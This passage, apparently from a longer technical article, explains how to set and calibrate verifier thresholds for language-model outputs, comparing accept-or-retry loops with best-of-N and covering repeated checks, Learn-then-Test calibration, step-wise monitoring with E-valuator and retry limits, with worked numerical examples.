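A threshold loop has the same problem. With these scores and a pass rate of 30%, a threshold of 7 gives 76% accuracy and takes 5.1 attempts, while a threshold of 9 gives only 61% and takes 90 attempts. So a builder should use labelled outputs to check the accuracy of accepted outputs at several high thresholds, rather than assume that the highest threshold is the most accurate.

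### Thresholds compared with best-of-N

Unlike best-of-N, a threshold loop can stop as soon as an output meets the threshold, which leaves more attempts for runs whose early outputs score too low. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, the threshold loop is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of attempts.

The example can test this, since its ROC points form a concave curve when joined by straight lines from the origin to the top-right corner. Dorner and colleagues also derive the accuracy of best-of-N from the ROC curve. For N = 2 it is p² + 2p(1 − p) × AUROC: either both outputs are correct, or exactly one is and it scores higher. The AUROC here is 0.87, so best-of-2 is right 46% of the time. Using their general formula for larger N gives:

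| Average attempts | Threshold loop | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 46% |
| 5 | 84% | 68% |
| 15 | 90% | 85% |
| 50 | 90% | 89% |

The threshold's advantage over best-of-N is greatest at moderate budgets and disappears at larger ones, because both methods have the same maximum performance. Best-of-50 relies on the few highest scores, as does a very strict threshold.

Besides concavity, the guarantee assumes that the loop may continue until it accepts an output and that a suitable threshold exists. It applies to a single question, with the threshold chosen to match N on that question. If a judge often gives the maximum score, there may be no threshold strict enough to match N. Dorner and colleagues found that even at the maximum threshold, the loop often accepted an output after only a few attempts.

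The verifier's curve is not guaranteed to be concave either. Best-of-N provably can't get worse with larger N on a question where the curve is concave, so the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw beyond 400 attempts suggests that their verifier's curve was not concave on at least some problems.

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with small open models from the Qwen3 and Llama families. The verifiers reasoned in writing and then gave a score from 0 to 10, which the researchers usually averaged over five runs. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they generated and scored 1,000 answers, then used these to estimate the ROC curve and simulate the two methods. The predictions closely matched the simulations, but both came from the same answers, so the match mainly confirms the algebra. The results on the shape of real ROC curves are more informative. On one question, best-of-N had almost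 the same accuracy with different verifiers up to N = 3, but its accuracy differed between verifiers at larger N. On another, the threshold loop beat best-of-N although one verifier's curve was not fully concave.

They also ran both methods on all the test questions in GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. A 1.7-billion-parameter model generated the answers, and 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter models verified them. The threshold loop could make at most 25 attempts, and they counted a question with no accepted answer as wrong. On both sets, the loop was more accurate at low compute, and best-of-N caught up at higher compute. On GSM8K, the two verifiers performed equally well at low compute but differed noticeably at higher compute, so testing only at low compute would have made the smaller one look good enough.

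### Unpredictable running time and parallel attempts

Best-of-N uses exactly N attempts, while the number of attempts in the threshold loop varies randomly and the builder controls it only indirectly. With the strict threshold in the example, runs average 14.9 attempts, but half finish within 10 and one in twenty takes more than 43. Users notice the slow runs more than they notice the average. Most real systems therefore cap the attempts, which leaves some tasks unanswered and changes both formulas.

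The other practical drawback is that a strict one-at-a-time loop has to wait for each verdict before it tries again, whereas best-of-N can generate all its outputs at once. Dorner and colleagues suggest that these two drawbacks are probably why researchers have given the accept-or-retry method little attention as a way of answering questions.

A compromise is to generate outputs in small batches and stop after the first batch that contains an accepted one. With the middle threshold, 70% of batches of five contain at least one accepted output. On average, the system waits for 1.4 rounds instead of 4.7 but generates 7.1 outputs instead of 4.7. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* shows that picking at random among the accepted outputs has the same precision as taking the first one accepted, so accuracy stays at 84% with this method. Picking the highest-scoring output in the batch can be more or less accurate,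 depending on how reliable the verifier's highest scores are.

### Requiring several passes

Requiring a noisy verifier to accept the same output several times makes it stricter without changing its threshold. If the runs are independent, requiring three passes changes the loose threshold's T = 0.9 and F = 0.3 to 0.9³ = 0.73 and 0.3³ = 0.027. With a pass rate of 30%, accuracy rises from 56% to 92%, and the expected number of attempts rises from 2.1 to 4.2. Both figures are better than the middle threshold's, but this method takes about 7.5 verifier calls per task, even if the system stops checking an output at its first rejection.

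The calculation fails if the verifier makes the same mistake every time. Suppose that its wrong rejections are still random, but that some of the wrong outputs it accepts will pass any number of repeated checks:

| What happens to wrong outputs | F after three passes | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every check is independent | 0.027 | 92% |
| 10% always pass, the rest pass at random | 0.11 | 74% |
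| 30% always pass, the rest never do | 0.30 | 51% |

In the last row, three checks are worse than one because they remove correct outputs and no wrong ones. In the middle row, three checks are best. Accuracy falls to 72% with five and 60% with ten because the extra checks keep rejecting correct outputs after removing nearly all the wrong ones they can. An extra check improves accuracy only if it reduces F by a larger factor than it reduces T.

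Persistent errors are common among language-model judges. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a third of wrong answers to MATH500 problems got past at least six of eight judges. It also studies majority voting, where an output needs most of the votes, not all. Adding votes lowers the best achievable precision if it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true acceptances. That happened with real judges on MATH500 but not on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

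Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, accepted a proof only after it had passed a check five times. They used this rule on the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A language model wrote a proof and tried to improve it. The same model, with a different prompt, then checked the proof line by line and listed critical errors and gaps in the justification. The model revised the proof in response and checked it again, repeating this cycle until the system accepted the proof or gave up on it because it kept showing serious faults.

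The system solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics competitions, had the same models pick the best of 32 attempts, and they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the five passes, because the system also had better prompts, more reasoning time and repeated revision.

Huang and Yang justify the rule by saying that, in their experience, the verifier seldom misses a critical error, and a few more runs would very likely catch one it had missed. They did not measure its error rates. Their argument holds only if misses are mostly random, but they ran two of the three models at a temperature of 0.1, which makes repeated checks more alike. The rule can also fail correct proofs, since one that passes a single check 90% of the time passes five in a row only 59% of the time.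 Huang and Yang report that the verifier did flag trivial gaps. An optional review of its list of faults, and the chance to revise, reduced the damage.

Asking the verifier different questions can make its checks less alike. In *When to Rethink*, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images and then judge their own answers. One model averaged 58.2% accuracy over five benchmarks when its verifier used only a general prompt about correctness, 60.9% with the best single prompt, and 63.1% with five prompts, which also asked about such things as visual evidence and possible contradictions. The system averages the five scores instead of requiring five separate passes, but it varies the prompts for the same reason.

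### Sending rejected steps to a stronger model

When a verifier rejects an output, a different model can write the replacement. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a method called RSD, in which a small draft model writes each reasoning step and a process reward model scores it from 0 to 1. If the score reaches the threshold, the system keeps the step. Otherwise, a larger target model writes a replacement, which the system keeps without checking, and the draft model continues from there.

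This limits each step to at most one draft and one replacement, so the wait is no longer open-ended. It also works at temperature zero, the setting used in the experiments, where resampling would not help.

The paper proves that if the target model may write only a limited share of the steps, a threshold gives the highest expected score from the reward model, because it sends the limited calls to the lowest-scoring drafts. The highest-scoring output is the most correct only if the scores are accurate. In a comparison of rules using similar compute, the threshold did best and keeping drafts at random did worst.

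The threshold sweep covered six benchmarks of mathematics and science. These are average accuracies for four combinations of mathematics models, with sizes in billions of parameters:

| Draft, target, verifier | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Target model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 7, 1.5 | 63.9% | 65.9% | 65.8% | 64.7% | 65.3% |
| 1.5, 7, 7 | 65.5% | 66.1% | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.3% |
| 1.5, 72, 1.5 | 68.6% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 71.8% | 71.8% |
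| 7, 72, 7 | 71.6% | 72.7% | 72.3% | 72.0% | 71.8% |

The paper recommends a threshold of 0.7 in general, and this is the best setting in three of the four rows. The exception combines the smallest draft model and verifier with the largest target model. In that row, accuracy keeps rising as the threshold increases to 0.9, where it only equals the accuracy of the target model alone. This would be consistent with the verifier accepting many weak drafts that the target model would have improved.

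Small differences in the table deserve little weight. GPQA Diamond, one of the six benchmarks, has only 198 questions but counts for a sixth of the average. In the first row, it accounts for half of the two-point gain between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.7. The paper also reports higher averages with the best threshold for each benchmark, but those thresholds were chosen using the same test results, so the gain would probably be smaller on new questions.

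The reduction in computation is clearer than the gain in accuracy. On MATH500, the combination in the last row reached 88.0% at a threshold of 0.7, against 85.6% for the target model alone, and used nearly 4.4 times less computation. With the 7-billion-parameter target model and verifier, the draft model completed 48% of the problems without help, ranging from 84% at the easiest of five difficulty levels to 19% at the hardest. The threshold therefore brought in the target model more often on harder problems, without a separate estimate of difficulty.

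### When changing the threshold makes little difference

Two later systems were even less sensitive to their thresholds. Zhu and colleagues call their model's accuracy "relatively stable" across the thresholds they tried, and the default of 0.5 was best on all five benchmarks. In *SkillFusion*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried thresholds of 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, and success rates changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. By contrast, the invented example gains 27 points between its loose and middle thresholds.

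A small calculation explains the difference. Suppose a higher threshold rejects an extra share m of all outputs, that a fraction b of these were correct, and that their replacements are correct with probability q. Accuracy then changes by

m(q − b).

Raising the threshold changes accuracy little if few outputs score between the old and new thresholds, or if the replacements are about as accurate as the outputs they replace. In the example, 55% of the outputs that the loose threshold accepts fail the middle one. Of those, 34% are correct, and the loop eventually replaces them with outputs that are correct 84% of the time. The gain is 0.55 × (0.84 − 0.34), or 27 points. In RSD, if 10% of the outputs fall in a band of scores and 75% of them are correct, replacing them with outputs from a target model that is right 80% of the time adds only half a point.

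Zhu and colleagues' system keeps both factors small. They trained it to score correct answers near 1 and wrong ones near 0, which leaves fewer scores in between. In one of their examples, three successive answers scored 0.27, 0.44 and 0.82, and only the last was right. The system would have returned it with any threshold above 0.44 and up to 0.82. The system also stops after three answers and returns the last one, even if its score is below the threshold. A very strict threshold therefore can't leave a question unanswered or cause a long search, and the system returns the same third answer under every threshold that rejects the first two.

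*SkillFusion* uses its threshold for a different purpose. It merges separately written sets of instructions for AI agents, using a language model to label pairs of instructions as conflicting, redundant or compatible. If the model's confidence in a label is below the threshold, a second call re-examines the label. Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 increased the share of re-examined pairs from 19.6% to 61.3%, but the share of changed labels rose only from 3.8% to 10.6%. Because the labels affect a task only indirectly, through the merged instructions, task results that barely change with this threshold are weak evidence about thresholds that decide whether a user receives an answer.

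Costs can rise even where accuracy is flat. The same change in *SkillFusion* raised the cost of model calls by 36%, with no clear improvement in success. When accuracy is flat across a range of thresholds, a builder should normally choose the cheapest one, after checking on labelled outputs that its false acceptance rate is also acceptable.

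## Calibrating a threshold to a stated error rate

A threshold may look accurate on labelled data partly by chance. If it accepts 80 outputs and 3 are wrong, the observed error rate is 3.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 11%. Calibration methods account for this uncertainty, so a builder can promise, for example, that at most 10% of accepted outputs are wrong.

The promise involves two numbers. The target, α, is the highest error rate the builder will tolerate among accepted outputs, where the error rate is one minus accepted accuracy. δ is the chance that unlucky data leads to a threshold that misses the target. For example, if α is 10%, δ is 5%, and many builders each collected their own data and followed the method, no more than about one in twenty would get a threshold with a true error rate above 10%.

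### The calibration set

The calibration set consists of labelled outputs that the builder uses only to choose the threshold. It can't include outputs from the verifier's training data, because a verifier usually scores those more accurately than new ones.

The guarantee also requires the calibration outputs and the future outputs to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the combined collection is equally likely. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* (2026) notes that independent samples from the same source meet this condition. If the future outputs will answer customer questions, calibrating on last month's customer questions may come close to meeting it, but calibrating on textbook questions does not.

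Several attempts at one problem are not independent, since a generator that misreads the problem will probably fail every time. Three hundred attempts at 60 problems therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of 300 problems. The simplest remedy is to use one attempt per problem.

### How many accepted outputs a guarantee needs

Suppose the true error rate among accepted outputs is 5%. The chance that n of them contain no errors is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 59. So 59 accepted outputs without an error are enough to rule out a 5% error rate at 95% confidence. In general, with no errors, the builder needs

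n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

Each error in the sample raises the requirement. At 95% confidence, the numbers of accepted outputs are:

| Target error rate | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Rejected outputs don't count towards these totals. If the threshold accepts one output in five, the builder has to label about 295 outputs to get 59 accepted ones.

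### Learn-then-Test, step by step

The table covers a single threshold fixed in advance. A builder who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one gives luck more chances. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For an acceptance threshold, one version of their procedure is:

1. Choose α and δ, and list the candidate thresholds from strictest to loosest, without looking at the calibration labels.
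2. At the first threshold, count the accepted outputs, N, and the wrong ones among them, E.
3. Compute the p-value, the probability of E or fewer errors in N outputs if the true error rate were exactly α.
4. If the p-value is at most δ, the threshold passes. Move to the next one and repeat.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, accept nothing.

Here is an invented example with 300 labelled outputs, a 10% target and δ = 5%:

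| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 0 | 0% | 0.015 | Passes |
| 0.8 | 80 | 3 | 3.8% | 0.035 | Passes |
| 0.7 | 120 | 8 | 6.7% | 0.14 | Fails |
| 0.6 | 170 | 17 | 10% | – | Not tested |

The builder uses a threshold of 0.8. The observed error rate at 0.7 is also below the target, but a threshold with a true error rate of 10% would have an observed rate that low or lower 14% of the time.

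Testing thresholds in a fixed order requires no correction for the number of thresholds. The procedure can choose a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This holds even if the error rate doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises, which matters because wrong outputs sometimes get the highest scores.

The alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds and tests each one separately. In the example, each p-value would have to be at most 0.0125, so no threshold would pass.

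*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the guarantee holds however poor the underlying model is. With a weak verifier, the threshold usually accepts very few outputs.

*ThinkJev* (2026) used this procedure to decide when one component of a system could answer without further work. With a 5% target and the model Qwen3.5-27B, the component answered 24.5% of the test decisions, and 3.9% of those answers were wrong. With a 1% target, it answered none, because the procedure started at the strictest threshold and stopped there: either too few decisions qualified or the most confident answers already contained errors. For another model, the error rate was 10.5% against a target of 10%. An occasional miss like this is consistent with the guarantee, which allows for unlucky calibration data.

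### Why certificates so often accept nothing

Many builders have only a small calibration set, especially when an expert has to label each output. *Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) tested how useful guarantees are in that situation. Seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters wrote about 37,000 solutions for the whole study. The main tests used 295 to 1,387 solutions per model, all to GSM8K problems, and each model had between 67 and 158 calibration problems. Five signals served as verifiers: the model's confidence in its own words, features of the written steps, two methods of decoding the model's internal activity into words, and a probe, a simple classifier trained directly on that activity.

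The standard method tested up to 20 thresholds with a Bonferroni correction and δ = 10%. Balaji uses the term "certificate" for a threshold that passes the test. The correction replaces δ with δ/20 in the sample-size formula, so a certificate for a 10% target error rate needs at least 51 accepted solutions without an error, and one for a 5% target needs 104. Four of the seven calibration sets had fewer than 104 problems. At the 5% target, every signal accepted less than 0.1% of solutions on average.

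Certification was difficult for Qwen3-8B, which was wrong on about 9% of problems. A certificate for that error rate needed 58 accepted solutions with no errors, but the calibration set had only 74 solutions, about seven of them wrong. To meet that requirement, a verifier that ranked solutions only slightly better than chance would have had to place all seven among the 16 lowest-scoring.

Balaji repeated the calibration 1,000 times for each combination of model and signal. When the target error rate was three quarters of the model's own, the method issued a certificate in 10% of runs on average. It accepted 5% of solutions, counting runs that accepted none.

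These refusals also weaken the guarantee, because they count as runs without a failure. A method that issues certificates in only 0.4% of runs can keep its overall failure rate below 10% even if every certificate is wrong. In general, the chance that an issued certificate is wrong can be as high as δ divided by the share of runs that issue one. In one simulation with 78 calibration problems, 0.4% of runs issued certificates, and 69% of those certificates were wrong. Most of the wrong ones missed narrowly, typically with a true error rate of about 12% against a target of 11%. Still, a builder who gets a certificate after trying several weak verifiers has reason to doubt it.

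Balaji's improved method tests thresholds in a fixed order but skips those that accept too few solutions to pass. It chooses the thresholds and the starting point without using the calibration labels. If it started at the first threshold that could pass, a single error would end the test, so it usually starts at one expected to accept two to four times as many solutions. At the same target as before, it issued certificates in 28% of runs instead of 10%, and average acceptance rose from 5% to 16%.

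A better verifier also increases the share of solutions accepted. The probe accepted more than the confidence signal on all seven models, and acceptance depended more on the signal's AUROC than on the model's accuracy. In simulations with a 16% error rate, a 12% target and a verifier with an AUROC of 0.76, about 200 calibration problems were enough to obtain a certificate in most runs, and about 500 were enough to accept half of all solutions. With an AUROC of 0.66, 3,000 problems were not enough to accept half. A builder can run this kind of simulation before paying for any labels.

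### Two thresholds with a stronger check between them

A system can seek a better judgment on uncertain outputs instead of rejecting them all. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a language-model judge searches the web and judges again when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold calibrated on human labels. If its uncertainty is still too high, a person reviews the case.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, use two thresholds. The system accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, rejects those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to a strong check, such as a person or a much better model. Kiyani and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal if the score w is the true probability that the output is correct. Suppose a strong check has a loss of 1, a wrong acceptance 10 and a wrong rejection 4. The expected loss is then 10(1 −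 w) for accepting and 4w for rejecting. Accepting has a lower expected loss than the strong check when w is above 0.9, and rejecting does when w is below 0.25, so these are the two thresholds.

Real scores are rarely true probabilities, so their algorithm adjusts both thresholds as it works. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, extend it to a pool of cheap verifiers, each with its own pair of thresholds. Write τ_A for the upper threshold, τ_R for the lower one, and F* and R* for the target false acceptance and false rejection rates. After a strong check on an output with score s, the update is:

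```
If the output was wrong:
    τ_A = τ_A + η × (1[s > τ_A] − F*) / q
If the output was correct:
    τ_R = τ_R + η × (R* − 1[s ≤ τ_R]) / q
```

Here η is a small step size, 1[...] equals 1 if the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and q is the probability that an output in that region gets a strong check. If an update would make the thresholds cross, the algorithm sets the threshold being updated equal to the other one.

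The system checks every output between the thresholds (q = 1). It also checks a few outputs outside them at random, since it could not otherwise detect the wrong outputs it accepts. Suppose it checks a tenth of the outputs above τ_A, with η = 0.01 and F* = 20%. Each wrong output found there raises τ_A by 0.01 × 0.8 / 0.1 = 0.08, while each one found between the thresholds lowers τ_A by 0.002. These movements balance when 20% of wrong outputs score above τ_A, which matches the target F*.

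Unlike Learn-then-Test, this method doesn't assume exchangeability, and tasks may change in any way over time. With probability at least 1 − δ, after N wrong outputs, the false acceptance rate for a single verifier is at most F* plus

(1 + 2η/q) / (ηN) + √(2 ln(4/δ) / (Nq)) + ln(4/δ) / (3Nq),

where q is now the smallest checking probability. A matching bound covers false rejections.

With the settings above and δ = 5%, the extra terms add 43 percentage points after 1,000 wrong outputs and 3 points after 100,000. The guarantee covers the false acceptance rate, so it doesn't determine the error rate among accepted outputs, which still depends on the pass rate.

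Hajihashemi and Shen tested the pool on mathematics, algebra, logic puzzles and factual questions, with 200 to 600 problems in each set. GPT-4o-mini wrote five candidate answers per problem. The cheap verifiers were two small Qwen models, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 against 1 for a strong check. The strong check was GPT-4o on two of the sets and an exact program on the other two. Both error targets were 20%. These are the results for the 400 mathematics problems:

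| Method | Problems solved | False acceptances | False rejections | Cost per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller verifier alone | 67.8% | 76.6% | 8.5% | 0.37 |
| Larger verifier alone | 69.8% | 58.5% | 8.1% | 0.34 |
| Pool of both | 73.3% | 16.5% | 19.2% | 0.31 |

The pool met both targets on all four sets, with the highest accuracy and lowest cost each time. As the mathematics problems got harder, it shifted from the smaller verifier to the larger one. However, the gain may not come from switching verifiers, because the pool's scores also used agreement among the five candidate answers. That addition matters because both verifiers gave wrong mathematics answers an average score of about 0.83. The single-verifier runs used Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, which has the same type of guarantee, yet their false acceptance rates were far above the target, so the guarantee probably means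 little over a few hundred problems.

The two-threshold rule saves more strong checks when the weak verifier's scores are more decisive. When Kiyani and colleagues tested it on small Sudoku puzzles, running a strong check on every move solved 44.2% of puzzles with 5.32 checks per puzzle, while the rule solved 43.1% with 2.87. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak verifier's scores were less decisive, the rule solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 when the strong check was always used.

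### Why checking after every step inflates errors

A step verifier checks the same trajectory many times, and each check could wrongly reject it. Suppose each check has a 5% chance of stopping a trajectory that would have ended correctly. If ten checks are independent, a good trajectory survives all of them with probability 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so the system stops 40% of its good trajectories. With twenty independent checks, it stops 64%.

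In practice, checks are not independent, because each one covers most of the same text as the last. The chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is between 5%, if the alarms always coincide, and 50%, if they never do.

*Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses the same problem in image generators, which build a picture over many steps. It gives two remedies that also suit chains of reasoning. The simpler one divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of steps, so ten checks at 0.5% each cause false alarms on at most 5% of good trajectories. This is stricter than necessary if the alarms tend to coincide. The other remedy takes the most suspicious score from each good calibration trajectory and sets the threshold so that few of these maximums exceed it. A single threshold then covers the whole trajectory, whatever its length.

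### E-valuator and sequential testing

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) combines the second remedy with a better measure of suspicion. After each step, it divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a failed trajectory by the probability of seeing them in a successful one. A ratio of 6 means that the scores are six times as probable in a failed trajectory as in a successful one.

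Ville's inequality makes this ratio suitable for repeated checking. In a successful trajectory, the ratio behaves like the money of a gambler who starts a fair game with one coin. The expected amount stays at one coin however long the game lasts, so the chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 1 in 20. Stopping whenever the ratio reaches 20 therefore causes false alarms on at most 5% of successful trajectories, regardless of the number of steps.

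Nobody knows the exact ratio, so E-valuator estimates it. For each step number, a simple classifier learns to predict the chance of success, g, from the scores so far. If a share π of all trajectories succeed, the estimated ratio is

(1 − g)/g × π/(1 − π).

With a 60% success rate and a predicted chance of 20%, this is 4 × 1.5 = 6. The labels only need to record whether each trajectory ended correctly, which takes much less work than labelling every step.

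Ville's inequality gives no guarantee when the ratio is an estimate. E-valuator therefore uses half of the calibration data to learn the ratio and the other half to set the threshold from the maximum ratios of successful trajectories. With 100 successful trajectories, a 10% false alarm target and δ = 5%, the threshold is the 96th smallest maximum. Four of the 100 exceed it instead of ten, which allows for bad luck in the sample. The earlier formula for the minimum sample still applies, so a 5% target at 95% confidence needs 59 successful trajectories. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that the calibrated threshold can catch more failures than Ville's threshold, but that the calibrated guarantee holds only with high probability over the calibration data.

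Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator on six sets of mathematics and general questions, with two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning in steps. The verifiers were fairly weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70. E-valuator kept to the false alarm target on every set. On HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop questions, the results for a 40% target were:

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
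|---|---|---|
| Verifier's own scores, no calibration | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold from a variant of Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's own scores, calibrated on the maximum | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Calibrating on the maximum controls false alarms, and the ratio recovers most of the ability to catch failures. Even with a very permissive 40% target, though, 22% of the failures went undetected. E-valuator limits only false rejections, so a trajectory that finishes without an alarm is not guaranteed to be correct.

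Stopping early also saves tokens, the units of text that a model generates. On mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would leave accuracy at about 48%, so the benefit is small by itself. The best result on any set was 90% of the original accuracy for 80% of the tokens. The saved tokens would be more useful if the system used them for new attempts, which Sadhuka and colleagues suggest but did not test.

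They also show that a threshold needs this kind of calibration even when the scores are accurate probabilities. Suppose that, of 100,000 trajectories, 99,000 score 0.005 and 1,000 score 0.5, and that these scores are the exact probabilities of success. Then 495 trajectories in the low group succeed, and 500 in the high group. Rejecting every trajectory with less than a 1% chance of success discards 495 of the 995 successful ones, even though each rejected trajectory had only a 0.5% chance of success.

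### What breaks the guarantees

Learn-then-Test and E-valuator both assume that future outputs resemble the calibration set. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) uses Learn-then-Test to decide which programming tasks a model should attempt, but describes this assumption as too strong in practice.

Changing the generator invalidates the threshold's calibration, because the verifier's error rates depend on which model wrote the outputs. A new prompt or temperature can have a similar effect, and updating the verifier changes what the scores mean. Each of these changes requires a new calibration set.

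Calibrated thresholds fail most visibly when the new task is harder. Balaji applied thresholds calibrated on GSM8K to the same models' answers on benchmarks covering science, common sense and logic. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. In the typical case, the error rate among accepted answers was 94% of the rate among all answers, so the verifier barely lowered the error rate.

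The effect of selecting among solutions is harder to notice, because the generator, the verifier and the tasks all stay the same. Balaji calibrated thresholds on single solutions, then applied them to the highest-scoring of up to 32. Choosing the top score favours wrong solutions that the verifier overrates. The error rate among accepted solutions rose from about 9% to 15% for the probe on Qwen3-4B, against a target of about 10%. It also exceeded the target for the confidence signal on both models tested, but did not rise for the probe on Qwen3.5-4B. Calibrating on solutions selected in the same way restores the guarantee, but for three of the four main combinations the method then accepted at most 0.5% of solutions.

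An accept-or-retry loop can exceed its target error rate even without choosing the top-scoring output, because it retries hard tasks more often. In the earlier mix, half the tasks have a pass rate of 55% and half have 5%. With a verifier that accepts 60% of correct outputs and 5% of wrong ones, 16% of accepted first attempts are wrong. If the loop retries every task until it accepts an output, 34% of the returned outputs are wrong. The actual error rate would therefore be about twice the rate stated for a threshold calibrated on first attempts.

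To avoid this, a builder can calibrate the whole loop, counting one returned output per task. This is practical if the builder generates and scores all the permitted attempts for each calibration task in advance, because a program can then replay the loop at every candidate threshold. The builder must have a label for every output that any replay returns.

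## Setting the retry limit when each attempt starts afresh

Replaying a loop on labelled tasks also shows how the retry limit affects the results. With the same generator, verifier and threshold, the system answers more tasks as the limit rises, but a growing share of the new answers is wrong.

This doesn't happen on a single task with a fixed pass rate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, write the chance of failing within R attempts as

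failure = ρ^R + (1 − ρ^R)α,

where ρ is the chance that the verifier rejects an attempt and α is the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. More attempts shrink ρ^R, the chance of running out, but leave α unchanged. Accepted accuracy falls only when the system handles a mixture of tasks.

### A hundred tasks, half of them impossible

Suppose each of the generator's attempts has a 60% chance of being correct on 50 of 100 tasks and no chance on the other 50. The verifier accepts 60% of correct outputs (T = 0.6) and 5% of wrong ones (F = 0.05). An attempt at a solvable task then ends in a correct acceptance 36% of the time, a wrong acceptance 2% of the time and a rejection 62% of the time. On an impossible task, 5% of attempts end in a wrong acceptance and 95% in a rejection.

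| Retry limit | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Accuracy of all accepted outputs | Accuracy of those accepted on the last permitted attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 3.5 | 78.5 | 84% | 84% |
| 2 | 29 | 6.5 | 64 | 82% | 79% |
| 5 | 43 | 14 | 43 | 76% | 55% |
| 10 | 47 | 23 | 30 | 67% | 13% |
| 20 | 47 | 35 | 18 | 58% | 0.2% |

Most of the solvable tasks leave the loop early. After five attempts, about 5 of them remain, along with 39 impossible ones. The next fifteen attempts add 4 correct answers and 21 wrong ones.

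The best limit depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Let a correct answer earn one point, a wrong one lose c points, and no answer count as zero:

| Retry limit | c = 1 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| 1 | 14.5 | **4.0** | −10.0 |
| 2 | 22.7 | 3.2 | −22.8 |
| 5 | **29.3** | −11.8 | −66.6 |
| 20 | 12.7 | −91.5 | −230.3 |

If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the best limit is five attempts. If the penalty is four times the reward, the best limit is one attempt. At eight times the reward, it is zero, so the system should not attempt the tasks.

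The last column of the first table explains these results. If compute is free, another attempt is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of the outputs it adds are correct. That share is 50% for c = 1, 80% for c = 4 and 89% for c = 8. Of the outputs accepted on the fifth attempt, 55% are correct, but only 45% would be on the sixth, so the limit for c = 1 is five attempts. A builder can estimate the same column by grouping the accepted outputs in a replay by attempt number, although the estimates for late attempts are rough because those attempts produce few acceptances. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) develops a formal stopping rule that controls the share of accepted proposals that are false, even when the generator adapts its search to the verifier.

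### Hard tasks and impossible tasks

A task is worth attempting at all only if its pass rate is above

cF / (T + cF),

which is 7.7% for c = 1, 25% for c = 4 and 40% for c = 8 in this example. Above that rate, every attempt has a positive expected value, so only the cost of compute gives a reason to stop. Below it, even the first attempt loses on average. A retry limit helps because the system doesn't know which kind of task it has, and each rejection makes a hard one more likely. If the system could recognise the 50 solvable tasks and skip the others, it would gain 26 points even at c = 8.

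The best limit therefore depends heavily on whether the difficult tasks are impossible or merely hard. If the generator solved them 10% of the time instead of never, there would be no best limit at c = 1, because every further attempt would gain more than it lost.

Recent results show both patterns. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering, GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game-development tasks on the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) gave Qwen3.8-Max three attempts at about 3,000 tasks. It solved 685 on the first attempt and 838 within three, and in 20 of the 46 families of tasks it solved none. On the other 2,200 or so tasks, a loop with an imperfect verifier would keep accepting wrong outputs. But in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), a model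 made eight attempts at each of 1,087 programming tasks and solved 379 every time, 138 never and 570 some of the time, so later attempts still find correct solutions.

### Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's experiment

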